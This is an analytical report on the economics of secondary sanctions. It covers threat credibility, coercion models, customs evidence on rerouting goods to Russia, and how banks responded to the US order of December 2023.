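A data centre operator that cannot get new chips loses future Chinese business along with the rest, so *g* and *L* are hard to separate. Carrying on is then worth about *g* − *p*(*g* + *L*) − *c*. If *c* is zero, an operator that expects US$40 million from a Chinese tenant and US$10 million from everyone else would carry on until the chance of exclusion reached 80 per cent. The threat of a future cut-off has little effect on such a firm compared with refusing it a licence for the chips or persuading its lenders to wait.

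### Why a threat can work without being used

The multinational in the table gives up the targeted business once it puts the chance of exclusion at 0.04 per cent, even if it has never seen a similar company punished. If every large company reasons this way, Washington never has to punish one, and no such cases will be on record.

A firm's risk also depends on how many others are breaking the rule. Suppose the Treasury has the staff to investigate and list 500 foreign companies a year. If 600 are breaking the rule, each is likely to be listed and most will stop, which raises the risk for the rest. If 50,000 are breaking it, each faces a 1 per cent chance and few have reason to stop. The same staff and the same law can sustain near-total compliance or very little, depending on what firms expect of one another. A government gains most from a public crackdown before the trade has grown.

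The firm must also believe that the government would carry out the threat. Punishing a foreign firm also harms the punisher, and Han (2012), in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions*, shows that this makes the threat not credible in a single encounter. It becomes credible when the parties expect to deal with each other again, since a government that backs down once will find the next threat harder to make. The threat is less credible against a large firm. Excluding a small firm would do Washington almost no harm, but one of China's largest banks knows that its exclusion would disrupt trade with the United States itself.

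### Threatening firms or their governments

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the same choice for a whole world economy. A dominant country, the hegemon, offers each foreign firm a contract that lets it keep buying the hegemon's inputs only if it does what the hegemon asks. The firm accepts if it earns at least as much as it would without those inputs. This is the rule above with *p* equal to one and *c* equal to zero, so the firm gives up the trade if *g* is no greater than *L*.

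The hegemon makes its offer last, so it can demand the full difference between what the firm earns with access and what it would earn without it. This leaves the firm no better off than if it had been cut off. The firm's government can foresee this, and it can help only by raising what the firm would earn without access. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, each government bans the hegemon's service altogether and subsidises a home-grown one, so every country loses the benefits of a shared system. In the general model this is only a tendency, but it explains why a country might pay for an inferior payment network or chip that it hopes never to depend on.

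The hegemon can avoid this by promising to take only a small, fixed share of what foreigners gain from its system. If foreigners believe the promise, they keep using the system, and both sides do better than under unlimited coercion. On this view, international rules that bind the strongest country help preserve its power.

The theory assumes that the hegemon catches every firm that refuses to comply, so it does not account for evasion through an intermediary. It also assumes that governments can build alternatives in advance using any taxes and subsidies they choose. But Malaysia cannot create a rival to Nvidia through subsidies, and its nearest alternative is a Chinese chip that BIS also restricts.

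A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), examines when the hegemon should threaten a government instead of its firms. Its example is a small European country that uses equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The equipment is worth more to each user when others use it too.

Suppose Huawei equipment earns a country's telecoms firms 9 million if all of them use it but only 5 million if few do, while American inputs earn them 6 million and another industry 1 million. If Washington threatens the telecoms firms one by one, each expects the others to give in, so they value the equipment at only 5 million and drop it to keep the 6 million. If Washington threatens the government instead, the government refuses, because giving up the equipment would lose the country 9 million and keeping it would lose 7 million. Now suppose American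 inputs earn the telecoms firms 4 million and the other industry 10 million. The firms won't give up Huawei entirely, but the government will, to protect the other industry.

This may help explain why BIS's November rule warns both the operators and governments that "tolerate evasion". The paper assumes that the home government does nothing while Washington threatens its firms, a simplification that the three economists admit matters. They also assume that a government can make its own firms obey, which the Emirati government did not manage, or did not try, to do over Iran.

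*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break in trade between every pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other, as a share of its economy. The United States loses a smaller share than its partner in all 79 of its pairs. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less. Vietnam would lose a tenth in a break with China, so a country in South-east Asia can be highly exposed to both the United States and China. These are short-run losses from cutting off all trade. Secondary sanctions usually hit single firms, so the figures are the most a government could fear.

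### Why allies undercut sanctions

In Early's theory, sanctions create a chance to profit by replacing the lost trade, and merchants in well-placed countries pursue it. Their governments then protect them because the business is valuable at home. Early calls this trade-based sanctions busting and distinguishes it from the rarer case in which a government supports the target with aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba.

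Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* finds, across 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990, that close American allies are more likely than other countries to become trade-based sanctions busters. His later book finds the same across 96 US cases from 1950 to 2002. Washington does not want to punish an ally it needs, so the ally's traders face a low *p* even when their *L* is large. Dubai's trade with Iran grew faster after the Emirates formed a defence pact with the United States in 1994. Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) names Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France among the countries whose trade helped Cuba withstand sanctions.

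His data end before the Treasury began to use secondary sanctions in earnest, so they cover a period when *p* was close to zero for nearly everyone. European banks now behave very differently. But Turkey and the Emirates are American partners and still rank near the top of Timofeev's list, so the alliance effect may persist where a country's traders have less to lose than its banks do.

Early also found that when Washington closes one route, the target often has others. *The Geometry of Inconvenience and Perverse Equilibria in Trade Networks* (Coopman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) suggests that closing routes could also backfire. In its trade model, sanctions that isolate the intermediary countries from one another and from the wider economy can leave a few of them making large profits as go-betweens. The paper proposes offering those countries better trade elsewhere. The model covers trade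 costs between countries and doesn't include firms deciding whether to risk a penalty, so its result is better treated as a possible risk than as a forecast.

### When secondary sanctions add something

Some third countries share the aim of the sanctions. Han (2018), in *The role and welfare rationale of secondary sanctions*, considers governments that would like the target to give way but find it too expensive to join the sanctions voluntarily. A threat from Washington commits them to a policy they favour but would not have kept up on their own, and may even leave them better off. Han uses this to explain why US pressure over Iran's nuclear programme succeeded.

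The argument depends on the third country wanting the outcome. European governments did want to stop an Iranian bomb, but it is much less clear that Malaysia or Thailand wants Chinese companies to have less computing power. If they do not, the benefit Han describes disappears and only coercion remains. *Extraterritorial Trade Sanctions*, a 2022 CESifo working paper, adds a condition about the target. In its model, such sanctions do not arise when outsiders can verify the one activity they object to. Outsiders can seldom verify what a Chinese developer trains on a rented cluster.

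### What frequent use and reversal do

Heavy use of threats can reduce *L*, because each threat gives foreign firms and governments another reason to build or buy alternatives. When the hegemon controls nearly all of an input, even a small alternative can remove much of its power, since exposure falls steeply as its share drops from that level. Sabatini and Isard (2025), of the London think tank Chatham House, raise a related concern that Western sanctions have pushed China, Russia, North Korea and Iran closer together. So far, the decline in *L* is more predicted than measured. Clayton et al. estimate that the United States and its partners still supply over 80 or 90 per cent of financial services in many countries.

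Policy reversals change *p*. The Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil for a time, then revoked the licence on 7 July 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), and suspended five other Iran licences in August. In February, President Trump set up tariffs on countries that trade with Iran. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has since ruled that the emergency powers law behind them does not authorise tariffs, so governments threatened with them had good reason to wait.

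Waiting is less attractive for a firm. Timofeev found that Washington had lifted only 18 of its 976 listings, so a company can lose its dollar access for years over a ban that lasts a few months. Firms may also stay away after a ban ends because it could return, and a government has less to bargain with if it cannot convincingly offer to lift its penalties. *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Secondary Sanctions* argues that reversals such as the lifting and reimposition of the Iran measures make it harder for the United States to re-engage with Iran and weaken its secondary sanctions in general. It proposes using secondary sanctions only against countries that are violating their international legal obligations, because the sanctions are then legitimate under international law.

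Rules can also stay in force while enforcement fades. Free Russia Foundation's *The evolution of the US–Russia sanctions regime* warned in 2025 of "zombie sanctions" on Russia, after the new US administration had almost stopped adding names to the sanctions list. That October the administration sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil. For a trader in Istanbul, even an accurate estimate of *p* in June would therefore have been a poor guide by November.

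## Which exporters complied and which rerouted goods

If firms weigh exclusion in this way, those with a lot to lose in the sanctioning countries should have left the Russian trade after February 2022, and those with little to lose should have taken it over. Researchers can check this in customs records, which show which firms shipped what to Russia before and after about 40 governments banned many of the same goods. The main studies use records that end in 2023. Washington made 615 of the 976 listings in Timofeev's count after that, so the studies describe how firms behaved when the chance of punishment was still low.

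### Western affiliates and local firms

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, used shipment records from India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico, none of which joined the sanctions. They used a company database to identify each exporter's ultimate owner. For each type of owner, they compared exports to Russia of goods on the US control list (2,131 product codes, 38 per cent of the total) with exports of other goods, before and after the invasion. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed all trade with Russia equally, such as higher shipping costs.

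Affiliates of companies based in sanctioning countries cut their exports of sanctioned goods by 34 per cent relative to other goods. Domestic firms raised theirs by 36 per cent, and affiliates of other foreign companies by 6 per cent. Domestic firms also charged Russian buyers about 15 per cent more for sanctioned goods.

Governments may have banned exactly the goods that a country at war would want more of. But the pattern held when Li and colleagues predicted which goods would be on the Russian list using older US controls on Iran, North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Cuba, which could not have been a response to Russian demand in 2022.

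The sizes of these changes are less certain than their directions. The 34 and 36 per cent are regression coefficients on a scale close to a logarithm, read directly as percentages. Converted properly, they are a fall of about 29 per cent and a rise of about 43 per cent. The scale also keeps quarters with no trade in the data, so the estimates combine firms that started or stopped exporting with firms that sold more or less. Li and colleagues find that starting and stopping accounts for most of the effect. About three-quarters of the exporters in the sample before the war were Indian.

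In *Trading around Geopolitics*, Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026) used better records for a more important country, Turkey. Its statistical office gave them monthly exports for 2021 to 2023 by firm, product, destination, currency and payment method. They compared each firm's sales of a product to Russia with its sales of the same product elsewhere, excluding goods that Turkish customs recorded as re-exports. They found that Turkish exports to Russia rose by about 33 per cent relative to exports to other countries.

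More than 8,000 firms without Western owners began selling to Russia after the invasion, adding about US$2.8 billion a year. These firms resemble the newly founded trader in the model, which has so little to lose that it never stops. Turkish affiliates of Western companies (those at least 10 per cent owned by a European or American company) sold US$0.4 billion a year less than before. All other firms together sold US$3.3 billion more, so the affiliates' restraint made little difference to Russia.

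The "Western" category combines European and American owners, which differ greatly. The table converts the regression results into percentages. It covers only sales that continued, so it excludes firms that stopped selling a product to Russia altogether.

| Owner of the Turkish exporter | All goods | Sanctioned goods | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish or other non-Western | +35% | +41% | +22% |
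| European | +22% | +29% | −9% |
| American | −72% | −71% | −81% |

American-owned affiliates in Turkey almost gave up the Russian market, although there were few of them. European-owned affiliates that stayed sold more sanctioned goods to Russia than before, but their sales grew less than those of their Turkish competitors. They may have felt free to continue because EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and a Turkish subsidiary is a separate Turkish company. However, they held back most on goods that nobody had banned, which this legal distinction doesn't explain.

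Corsetti and colleagues attribute the affiliates' caution to fear of secondary sanctions and reputational damage, and they estimate the sales lost as a result. Before the invasion, Western affiliates sold Russia about US$870 million of goods a year. Had their sales grown like those of other exporters, they would have sold about US$233 million a year more, or 27 per cent of their pre-invasion sales. The tariff that would have reduced sales by the same amount depends on the trade elasticity, the percentage by which trade falls when prices rise by 1 per cent. A short-run elasticity estimate of 0.76 gives a tariff of 42 per cent. A long-run estimate of 2.0 gives 14 per cent, and 5.3 gives 5 per cent.

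The "up to 42%" figure thus depends heavily on the choice of elasticity. *Trading Around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the loss at US$50 million and the tariff at up to 376 per cent. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, though both versions find that the affiliates held back.

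### Customers deter more than suppliers

Li and colleagues also measured domestic firms' exposure to sanctioning countries through trade as well as ownership, using the share of each firm's 2021 exports that went to those countries and the share of its imports that came from them. Firms that exported a larger share to those countries later sold less of the sanctioned goods to Russia, while firms that imported a larger share from them sold more.

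The second result is surprising, because US rules apply most clearly to firms that handle Western goods. Li and colleagues attribute it to the penalties. A Treasury listing hurts a firm with American customers, but a firm that only buys from the West has more to fear from the Entity List, which BIS rarely used. In the four countries, 3,656 firms both imported from sanctioning countries and exported sanctioned goods to Russia after the invasion, and 993 of them imported and exported the same product. BIS put six firms from these countries on the Entity List for Russia-related violations, and the Treasury listed 35. Even if all 993 had broken the rules, which Li and colleagues do not claim, their chance of being put on the Entity List would have been about 0.6 per cent. A firm could lower that chance further by buying through a newly registered company.

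This explanation overstates the difference between the two lists. Americans may not sell to a company on the Treasury's list either, so a listing there also cuts off American inputs. The bigger difference is probably that a buyer can rebuild more easily than a seller. A buyer that loses its supplier can register another company and order from a distributor who asks few questions. A seller cannot so easily move its unpaid invoices, contracts and reputation to a new company.

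A simpler explanation for the buyers is that they may have had easier access to the goods. A firm that already imports German pumps is in the best position to resell them to Russia, however much it fears the penalty. Li and colleagues calculated import shares product by product and found that firms that had relied more on sanctioning countries for a product sold more of that same product to Russia, as this explanation predicts. If so, the import share measures opportunity as well as exposure. The result does not show that the threat to inputs had no effect, because these firms might have sold even more to Russia if they had had no suppliers to lose.

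The result for sellers could also reflect rising Western demand. Domestic firms increased their exports of sanctioned goods to the sanctioning countries too, by about 30 per cent relative to other goods. Firms with Western customers therefore had a growing market for the goods Russia wanted and less reason to sell to Russia. The regressions control for anything that affected all of a firm's products equally, but not for a rise in Western demand for the sanctioned ones. Li and colleagues did rule out firm size and a firm's share of high-technology exports as explanations, since neither changed the pattern.

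Indian domestic firms complied even less than Mexican ones, which Li and colleagues think may reflect Mexico's close trade ties with the United States. But Mexico is also far from Russia and had only 153 firms exporting there before the war, compared with more than 4,000 in India, so the comparison offers limited evidence.

The Turkish study is compatible with the finding on customers. Corsetti and colleagues find that Western affiliates still held back after accounting for how much each firm sold to the West, and conclude that their result reflects ownership and not sales to Western markets. Their test doesn't rule out a separate effect of Western sales. Li and colleagues find that ownership and trade links each matter when they include both.

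There is fairly good evidence that fear of losing customers deters firms, but the evidence that fear of losing suppliers does not deter them is weaker than it looks. This matters for AI chips because the threat there is to supply. Thousands of distributors sell pumps and ordinary electronics, so a firm cut off by one can try another, but advanced AI chips come from very few companies. Whether proxies can still get them depends on how chip smuggling works in practice.

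### How much of the trade was rerouting

Li and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of the domestic firms' increase to rerouting from sanctioning countries. For each product and quarter, they compared the domestic firms' imports from sanctioning countries with their exports to Russia and counted the smaller amount as rerouted. If Indian factories imported US$10 million of German bearings for their own machines, and other Indian firms made US$3 million of bearings and sold them to Russia, the method would count US$3 million as rerouted even though no German bearings went to Russia. Li and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a maximum.

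The evidence that some rerouting took place is firmer. After Russia invaded Ukraine, individual domestic firms became more likely to import a sanctioned product from a sanctioning country and export the same product to Russia within the same quarter, while affiliates of companies from sanctioning countries became less likely to do so.

Russian customs records allow a more direct measure because they list both where goods were shipped from and where they were made. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) looked at imports from ten places that stayed relatively friendly with Moscow, including China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from these places rose by 138 per cent on average, relative to other trade. About two-thirds of the increase came from goods made in sanctioning countries, and most of the rest came from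 goods made in some other third country. Goods that the friendly countries had made themselves contributed little. Importers had reason to lie about the origin of banned goods, so the true share from sanctioning countries may be higher.

None of the four countries in the study by Li and colleagues is among these ten, yet both studies estimate rerouting at about two-thirds. The Turkish records seem to show less rerouting. Among firms that exported to Russia both before and after the invasion, re-exports rose by only about two percentage points as a share of sales. But Turkey's customs service records re-exports under a separate procedure, so a dealer who imports a German machine, clears it through customs and later sells it to Russia may well appear as an ordinary exporter.

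Western affiliates had a less visible route to Russia through its neighbours. Li and colleagues find that affiliates in the four countries they study raised exports of sanctioned goods by about 13 per cent to a group of countries with close ties to Russia, while domestic firms, which could sell to Russia directly, showed no clear increase. If the affiliates had been unloading goods they could no longer sell in Russia, prices in those countries would probably have fallen, but they did not. Li and colleagues suspect that some affiliates were avoiding the sanctions.

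Corsetti and colleagues take a more favourable view of the Western affiliates, concluding that they did withdraw from the Russian market. Turkish exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 11 per cent, and the affiliates' sales there grew at the same rate as other firms'. Some of those goods may still have ended up in Russia. If all of the affiliates' extra sales to the three countries did, their lost sales to Russia would shrink from US$260 million a year, on a calculation that treats sanctioned and other goods separately, to US$163 million.

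### What Russia could no longer buy

Egorov and colleagues also measured how much the bans reduced Russia's imports overall. They matched the bans of 35 countries, which covered 36 per cent of Russia's imports by pre-war value, with Russian customs data to the end of 2023. They tracked each product by country of origin, such as German pumps. Imports of banned combinations fell by 55 per cent on average relative to other combinations, and by 72 per cent by the last quarter of 2023. Total imports of the affected products, from all countries, fell by 27 per cent. A second method, which compares the months just before and after each product was first banned, gives a fall of about 18 per cent.

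The two headline figures are averages over different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount replaced. Suppose, as an invented example, that Russia imported US$100 million of pumps before the war: 70 million from sanctioning countries, 10 million from friendly ones and 20 million from the rest. If imports from sanctioning countries fall by 55 per cent to 31.5 million, those from friendly countries rise by 138 per cent to 23.8 million, and the rest stay the same, the total falls by about a quarter to 75.3 million. Friendly countries' sales rise by a large percentage, but from a small base. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the actual increase made up for about half of the loss.

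Most of the replacements came indirectly from the same Western factories, so the gap between 55 and 27 per cent is mainly evidence of rerouting. It is weak evidence of whether Chinese manufacturers can make an equivalent pump, because few Russian importers seem to have switched to one by 2023. The gap also leaves out some kinds of substitution. If a Russian firm buys a similar product under an unbanned code, the purchase adds to the comparison group and makes the fall in banned products look larger than the real loss. Purchases of Russian-made pumps do not appear in import data.

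Company accounts suggest that Russian suppliers did not fill the gap. Firms that before the war had imported goods that were later banned lost about 13 per cent of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 18 per cent. Sales also fell across the industries that had relied most on these imports, so competitors did not make up the difference.

The exception was the goods that mattered most to the war. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified in Russian weapons. The total value of those imports may even have risen, though part of that could be due to higher prices. The average effect of controls can therefore be a poor guide to how well they work on a few strategic items, because a government that badly wants something can concentrate its money and smugglers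 on it.

A country at war wants more machinery and electronics than before, and those are the goods governments banned, so comparing Russia's imports of banned goods with its total imports can make the export bans look useless even if they worked. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Li and colleagues make this comparison and report that Russia's imports of sanctioned products fell by 22 per cent and its imports of all goods by 23 per cent. Egorov and colleagues instead compare banned products with others in the same broad category, which removes the part of the extra wartime demand shared by the whole category.

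The brief also says that Russia's imports of sanctioned products would have fallen by 76 per cent if firms in neutral countries had complied as well as Western affiliates did. That number is doubtful because the formula in the full paper multiplies the difference between the two groups, 0.66 in the regression, by two shares that cannot exceed one, so the fall can be at most 66 per cent. The estimate also assumes that India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico are typical of all neutral countries, including China.

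### Firms with little to lose

*Sanctions and Export Deflection*, a 2017 paper by Jamal Ibrahim Haidar, covers a longer period, following Iran's non-oil exporters from 2006 to 2011. After sanctions in 2008, about two-thirds of the exports lost in sanctioning countries went to other countries instead. The exporters had to cut their prices to win new customers. Washington was still waiving its secondary sanctions on Iran for most of that time, so the new customers had little reason to refuse.

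Most large buyers of Iranian oil stopped after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, but China's small independent refineries, many of them in Shandong province, did not. The ship-tracking firm Kpler put China's purchases of Iranian oil at about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025, most of Iran's seaborne exports. The independents buy it at a discount, pay in yuan and sell the fuel at home. They have hardly any American business to lose, unlike China's state oil companies, which borrow, trade and invest worldwide.

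The Treasury began listing these refineries in 2025, starting with Shandong Shouguang Luqing Petrochemical in March and Shandong Shengxing Chemical in April. By May, Reuters had reported that both were struggling to take delivery of crude and had begun selling fuel under other names. A refinery with no foreign business still depends on ports, shipowners and banks that do business abroad, so it is more exposed to sanctions than its own accounts suggest.

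In October 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a crude oil terminal at Rizhao, half owned by a subsidiary of the Chinese state oil company Sinopec. Sinopec diverted a tanker that had been heading there, but Chinese purchases of Iranian oil continued. Figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because a Treasury licence made some sales of Iranian oil lawful for part of the year, until 7 July.

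## What banks did when threatened

Even a trader with no American business needs a bank to pay its suppliers and collect from its customers. The United States threatened the banks in December 2023, and the large ones pulled back within about three months, before the Treasury had punished any of them. Much of the trade then moved to other banks.

### Why a bank is easier to move than a trader

Most foreign banks make dollar payments through correspondent accounts at US banks. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser maker that sells to Azerbaijan in dollars. JPMorgan debits the account of the buyer's bank, Citibank credits the account of the seller's bank, and the two American banks settle with each other through the Federal Reserve. If Citibank closes the Belarusian bank's account, all of that bank's customers lose this route, not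 only the fertiliser maker.

The bank also earns much less from a sale than the trader does. Suppose a trader sells US$200,000 of machine tools to Russia at a margin of 15 per cent and its bank charges 0.15 per cent to handle the payment (both figures are invented). The trader makes US$30,000 and the bank US$300. If a bank employee spends an afternoon checking the paperwork, the bank loses money even when the sale is lawful. A bank that earns US$2 million a year from all its Russian payments and has US$1 billion of dollar business at stake should stop once it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 0.2 per cent.

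The US can punish a bank for serving a client that has no dealings with an American bank. Blockworks' *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2026), a newsletter that cites the Wall Street Journal, describes the Emirati branch of Egypt's Banque Misr. According to the US Treasury, the branch routed as much as US$1.8 billion through US correspondent banks for companies that the Treasury believes belong to Iranian shadow-banking networks. As a penalty, the branch will lose its access to US correspondent accounts.

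Dollar correspondent banking is also concentrated in a few banks. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that ten banks account for 77 per cent of the dollar network's PageRank, a measure of how central each bank is to the network of correspondent accounts. The figure is 51 per cent for the euro and 52 per cent for the yuan. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list their correspondents, 90 per cent have a dollar correspondent and 34 per cent have a yuan correspondent.

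### What the order threatened

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorized secondary sanctions on banks serving Russia's arms industry. The order applied whether a bank had acted "knowingly or unknowingly" (Akin Gump, *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*, 2024).

Most secondary sanctions apply only to those who act knowingly, so a bank that checks its clients reasonably well can feel fairly safe. Under this order, careful checks lowered the risk, but only refusing all Russian payments could remove it. Moneyness, a payments blog, argued in February 2024 that this was why bankers were rushing to comply, and predicted a "big and permanent decline in Russian trade".

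### Banks pulled back before the Treasury listed any

Turkish banks were among the first to react. In February 2024 seven sources told Reuters that the order had disrupted or slowed some Turkish payments for Russian oil and some Russian payments for Turkish goods. Later that month Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, said that money flows between Russia and Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan had fallen significantly (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). He was describing his own department's policy and gave no figures. He also said that large banks, "from their CEOs on down", had asked the Treasury how to keep their access to the dollar.

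The big Chinese banks followed in the spring. BOFIT's *Putin goes to China; US sanctions affect Chinese and Russian bilateral trade* (2024), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites media reports that Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms. Banks asked both buyer and seller for extensive documents, and many stopped accepting any yuan payments from Russian firms, even though these need not pass through an American bank.

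The Moscow Times (2024) reports that about 80 per cent of payments from Russia to China were being returned at the end of March. This is the best-known figure for the scale of refusals, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous source in Russian business.

In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat by counting everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order, including the banks Sberbank and VTB, as part of the arms industry. The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024) reports, citing Kommersant, that Bank of China's Russian subsidiary then stopped dealing with Russian banks under US sanctions. The subsidiary had US$6.7 billion in assets and specialised in yuan payments between China and Russia. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia's weak spot*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that the subsidiary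 cut its net assets by about 40 per cent between April and September, and that in late August Emirati banks began rejecting yuan payments for Chinese electronics if the final customer was Russian.

The refusals mainly affected small and medium-sized Russian companies. Banking sources told Reuters that payments in "priority areas" still worked and that oil and grain exporters had no trouble getting paid (The Moscow Times, 2024). The sources attributed this to political will in both countries, so Chinese banks were probably not deciding on their own which Russian business to drop.

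The large banks had acted on the threat alone, before the Treasury made its first listing under the order, of the small Kyrgyz bank Keremet, in January 2025.

### What happened to trade

Chinese customs figures show exports to Russia falling in the spring of 2024 and recovering by the autumn.

| Period | Chinese exports to Russia, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | −16% |
| April 2024 | −13.5% |
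| August 2024 | +10% |
| October 2024 | +26.7% |
| Whole of 2024 | +4.1% |
| First half of 2025 | −9% |

The timing fits the explanation that banks caused the fall in exports. BOFIT reports a fall of only 3 per cent for the first four months of 2024 combined, so exports must still have been growing in January and February. They dropped when the large Chinese banks began restricting payments, rather than when Biden signed the order.

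According to BOFIT, Russians rushed to buy Chinese cars in 2023 before Moscow closed a tax loophole in April 2024, so vehicle exports would probably have fallen even without payment problems. Cars also distort the last row of the table. BOFIT's *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025) finds that exports other than vehicles rose by 4 per cent in the first half of 2025, and attributes the collapse in car sales to Russian fees on imported cars. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński think payment problems also reduced sales of sensitive goods such as excavators, lathes and machining centres in 2024. This is a reasonable inference, but they do not separate the effect of payment problems from other causes.

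The total had recovered by the end of the year. China exported US$115.5 billion of goods to Russia in 2024, according to customs data reported by Alice Li in *China-Russia trade surged to new heights in 2024, driven by Western sanctions*. The permanent decline that Moneyness had predicted did not happen, at least in trade with China.

Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan each exported about 20 per cent less to Russia in the first seven months of 2024 than a year earlier, while Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan exported more in the first half. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński suspect that some trade had moved to the second group to avoid the sanctions. Russia's total imports were US$187 billion in the first eight months, down from US$203 billion. The Gaidar Institute (2025) in Moscow reports that they were 5 per cent higher in the fourth quarter than a year before.

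The goods that mattered most to Washington were dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) compares yearly exports of individual products and finds that Kazakhstan sold Russia unusually large amounts of these goods in 2022 and 2023, but finds no statistically significant excess for 2024. The order may have contributed to this change, but Kazakhstan was also under other Western pressure, and annual data cannot separate the two effects. Nobody seems to have published a causal study of the order.

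### Smaller banks, middlemen and "clean" yuan

The trade recovered partly because it moved to banks with little to lose. China has more than 4,500 regional banks, and many kept their Russian clients, according to Prokopenko, an analyst quoted by bne IntelliNews. BOFIT reports that small banks with no other international operations gained market share. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński say that banks near the border filled part of the gap but lacked the staff and organisation to handle payments on the scale of the large state banks.

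Russian companies also hid the origin of their money. They registered subsidiaries in third countries with bank accounts there, or paid through agents with no formal link to Russia. Some used platforms that match Russian importers with exporters who hold "clean" yuan, meaning yuan that never passed through the Russian financial system. For example, an oil exporter with yuan in a Chinese account can pay a Chinese factory on an importer's behalf, and the importer repays the exporter in roubles inside Russia. No money crosses the border, so banks have no Russian payment to refuse. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński also mention cash, cryptocurrency, gold and attempts at barter.

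These routes are slower and cost more, but how much more is hard to establish. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński link the extra cost to Russian inflation, which was above 9 per cent in August 2024, but war spending and a shortage of workers were also pushing up prices.

Payment friction has lasted much longer than the fall in trade. *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, a Sberbank executive, told a conference in June 2026 that payment routes had become "many times more complex" and that intermediary banks often rejected payments without explaining why. In September the US Treasury warned foreign banks still dealing with VTB that they now ran an added risk because of VTB's ties to Iran, according to BFM.ru's *США расширили санкции против ВТБ из-за связей с Ираном* (2026). Some foreign banks had therefore presumably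 kept VTB as a client.

The yuan's share of Russia's export receipts also fell, from just over 40 per cent to just over 30 per cent in early 2024, according to Newsweek. The Greek site Bankingnews, in *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026), put it at 22 per cent in November 2026 and said that the rouble now dominated Russia's payments with Asia. The 22 per cent figure needs confirming from a stronger source, but the decline fits what Vedyakhin described.

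Some of the remaining payments are very hard to trace. Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026), in *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, investigate informal payment channels that run through places such as Sadovod, a clothing and appliance market in south-east Moscow. According to BlackSeaNews, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that a small, little-known Chinese bank had become a hub for billions in payments involving Russia and Iran. American officials could at least talk to the large banks, which kept detailed records.

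### Banning goods and cutting off banks

Data from before the order help explain why Washington turned to banks. *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, by Jiao and Wei, uses Russian customs records from 2016 to 2023. The records for the first two years also name the bank that handled each transaction, so Jiao and Wei assign every Russian firm to its main bank in 2017 and follow the trade of each bank's customers from 2020. They can then compare, for example, imports of Chinese pumps in the same month by customers of a bank that lost its connections and by customers of other banks.

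The paper covers three shocks. In March 2022 the EU barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In June it barred three more, including Sberbank. Meanwhile, many Western banks wound down their Russian business, generally without orders from their governments. The table compares the effect of each shock on Russian imports with that of Western export bans.

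| Measure | Imports from Western countries | Imports from non-Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT ban, March 2022 | −24% | −8% |
| SWIFT ban, June 2022 | −37% | +6% |
| Western banks' withdrawal | −49% | −27% |
| Goods under both EU and US export bans | −34% | +34% |

Export bans moved trade from Western to non-Western suppliers, as the studies of exporters also found. But Jiao and Wei conclude that financial sanctions cut trade with both groups. For imports from non-Western countries, that conclusion depends mostly on the departure of Western banks. The SWIFT bans had small effects that went in opposite directions.

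The Western banks' departure hurt Russia's trade with China because Russian firms relied heavily on those banks. In 2016 they handled about 47 per cent of Russian import transactions, and nearly nine in ten firms used a single bank for their trade with any given country. A firm that had paid its Chinese supplier through Citibank, for example, had to find a new bank. Total imports fell by about 42 per cent among customers of Western banks that shrank in Russia, and by about 11 per cent among customers of the few that grew.

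The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Firms may have changed banks between 2017 and 2022, which would blur the differences between groups and make the effects look smaller. The effects would look too large if firms that lost their banks also lost sales to rivals with working ones, because the comparison would count the same sale as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. Jiao and Wei use their estimates to calculate a loss of about US$6 billion a year in imports from China, but the true loss would be smaller if sales moved to rivals in this way.

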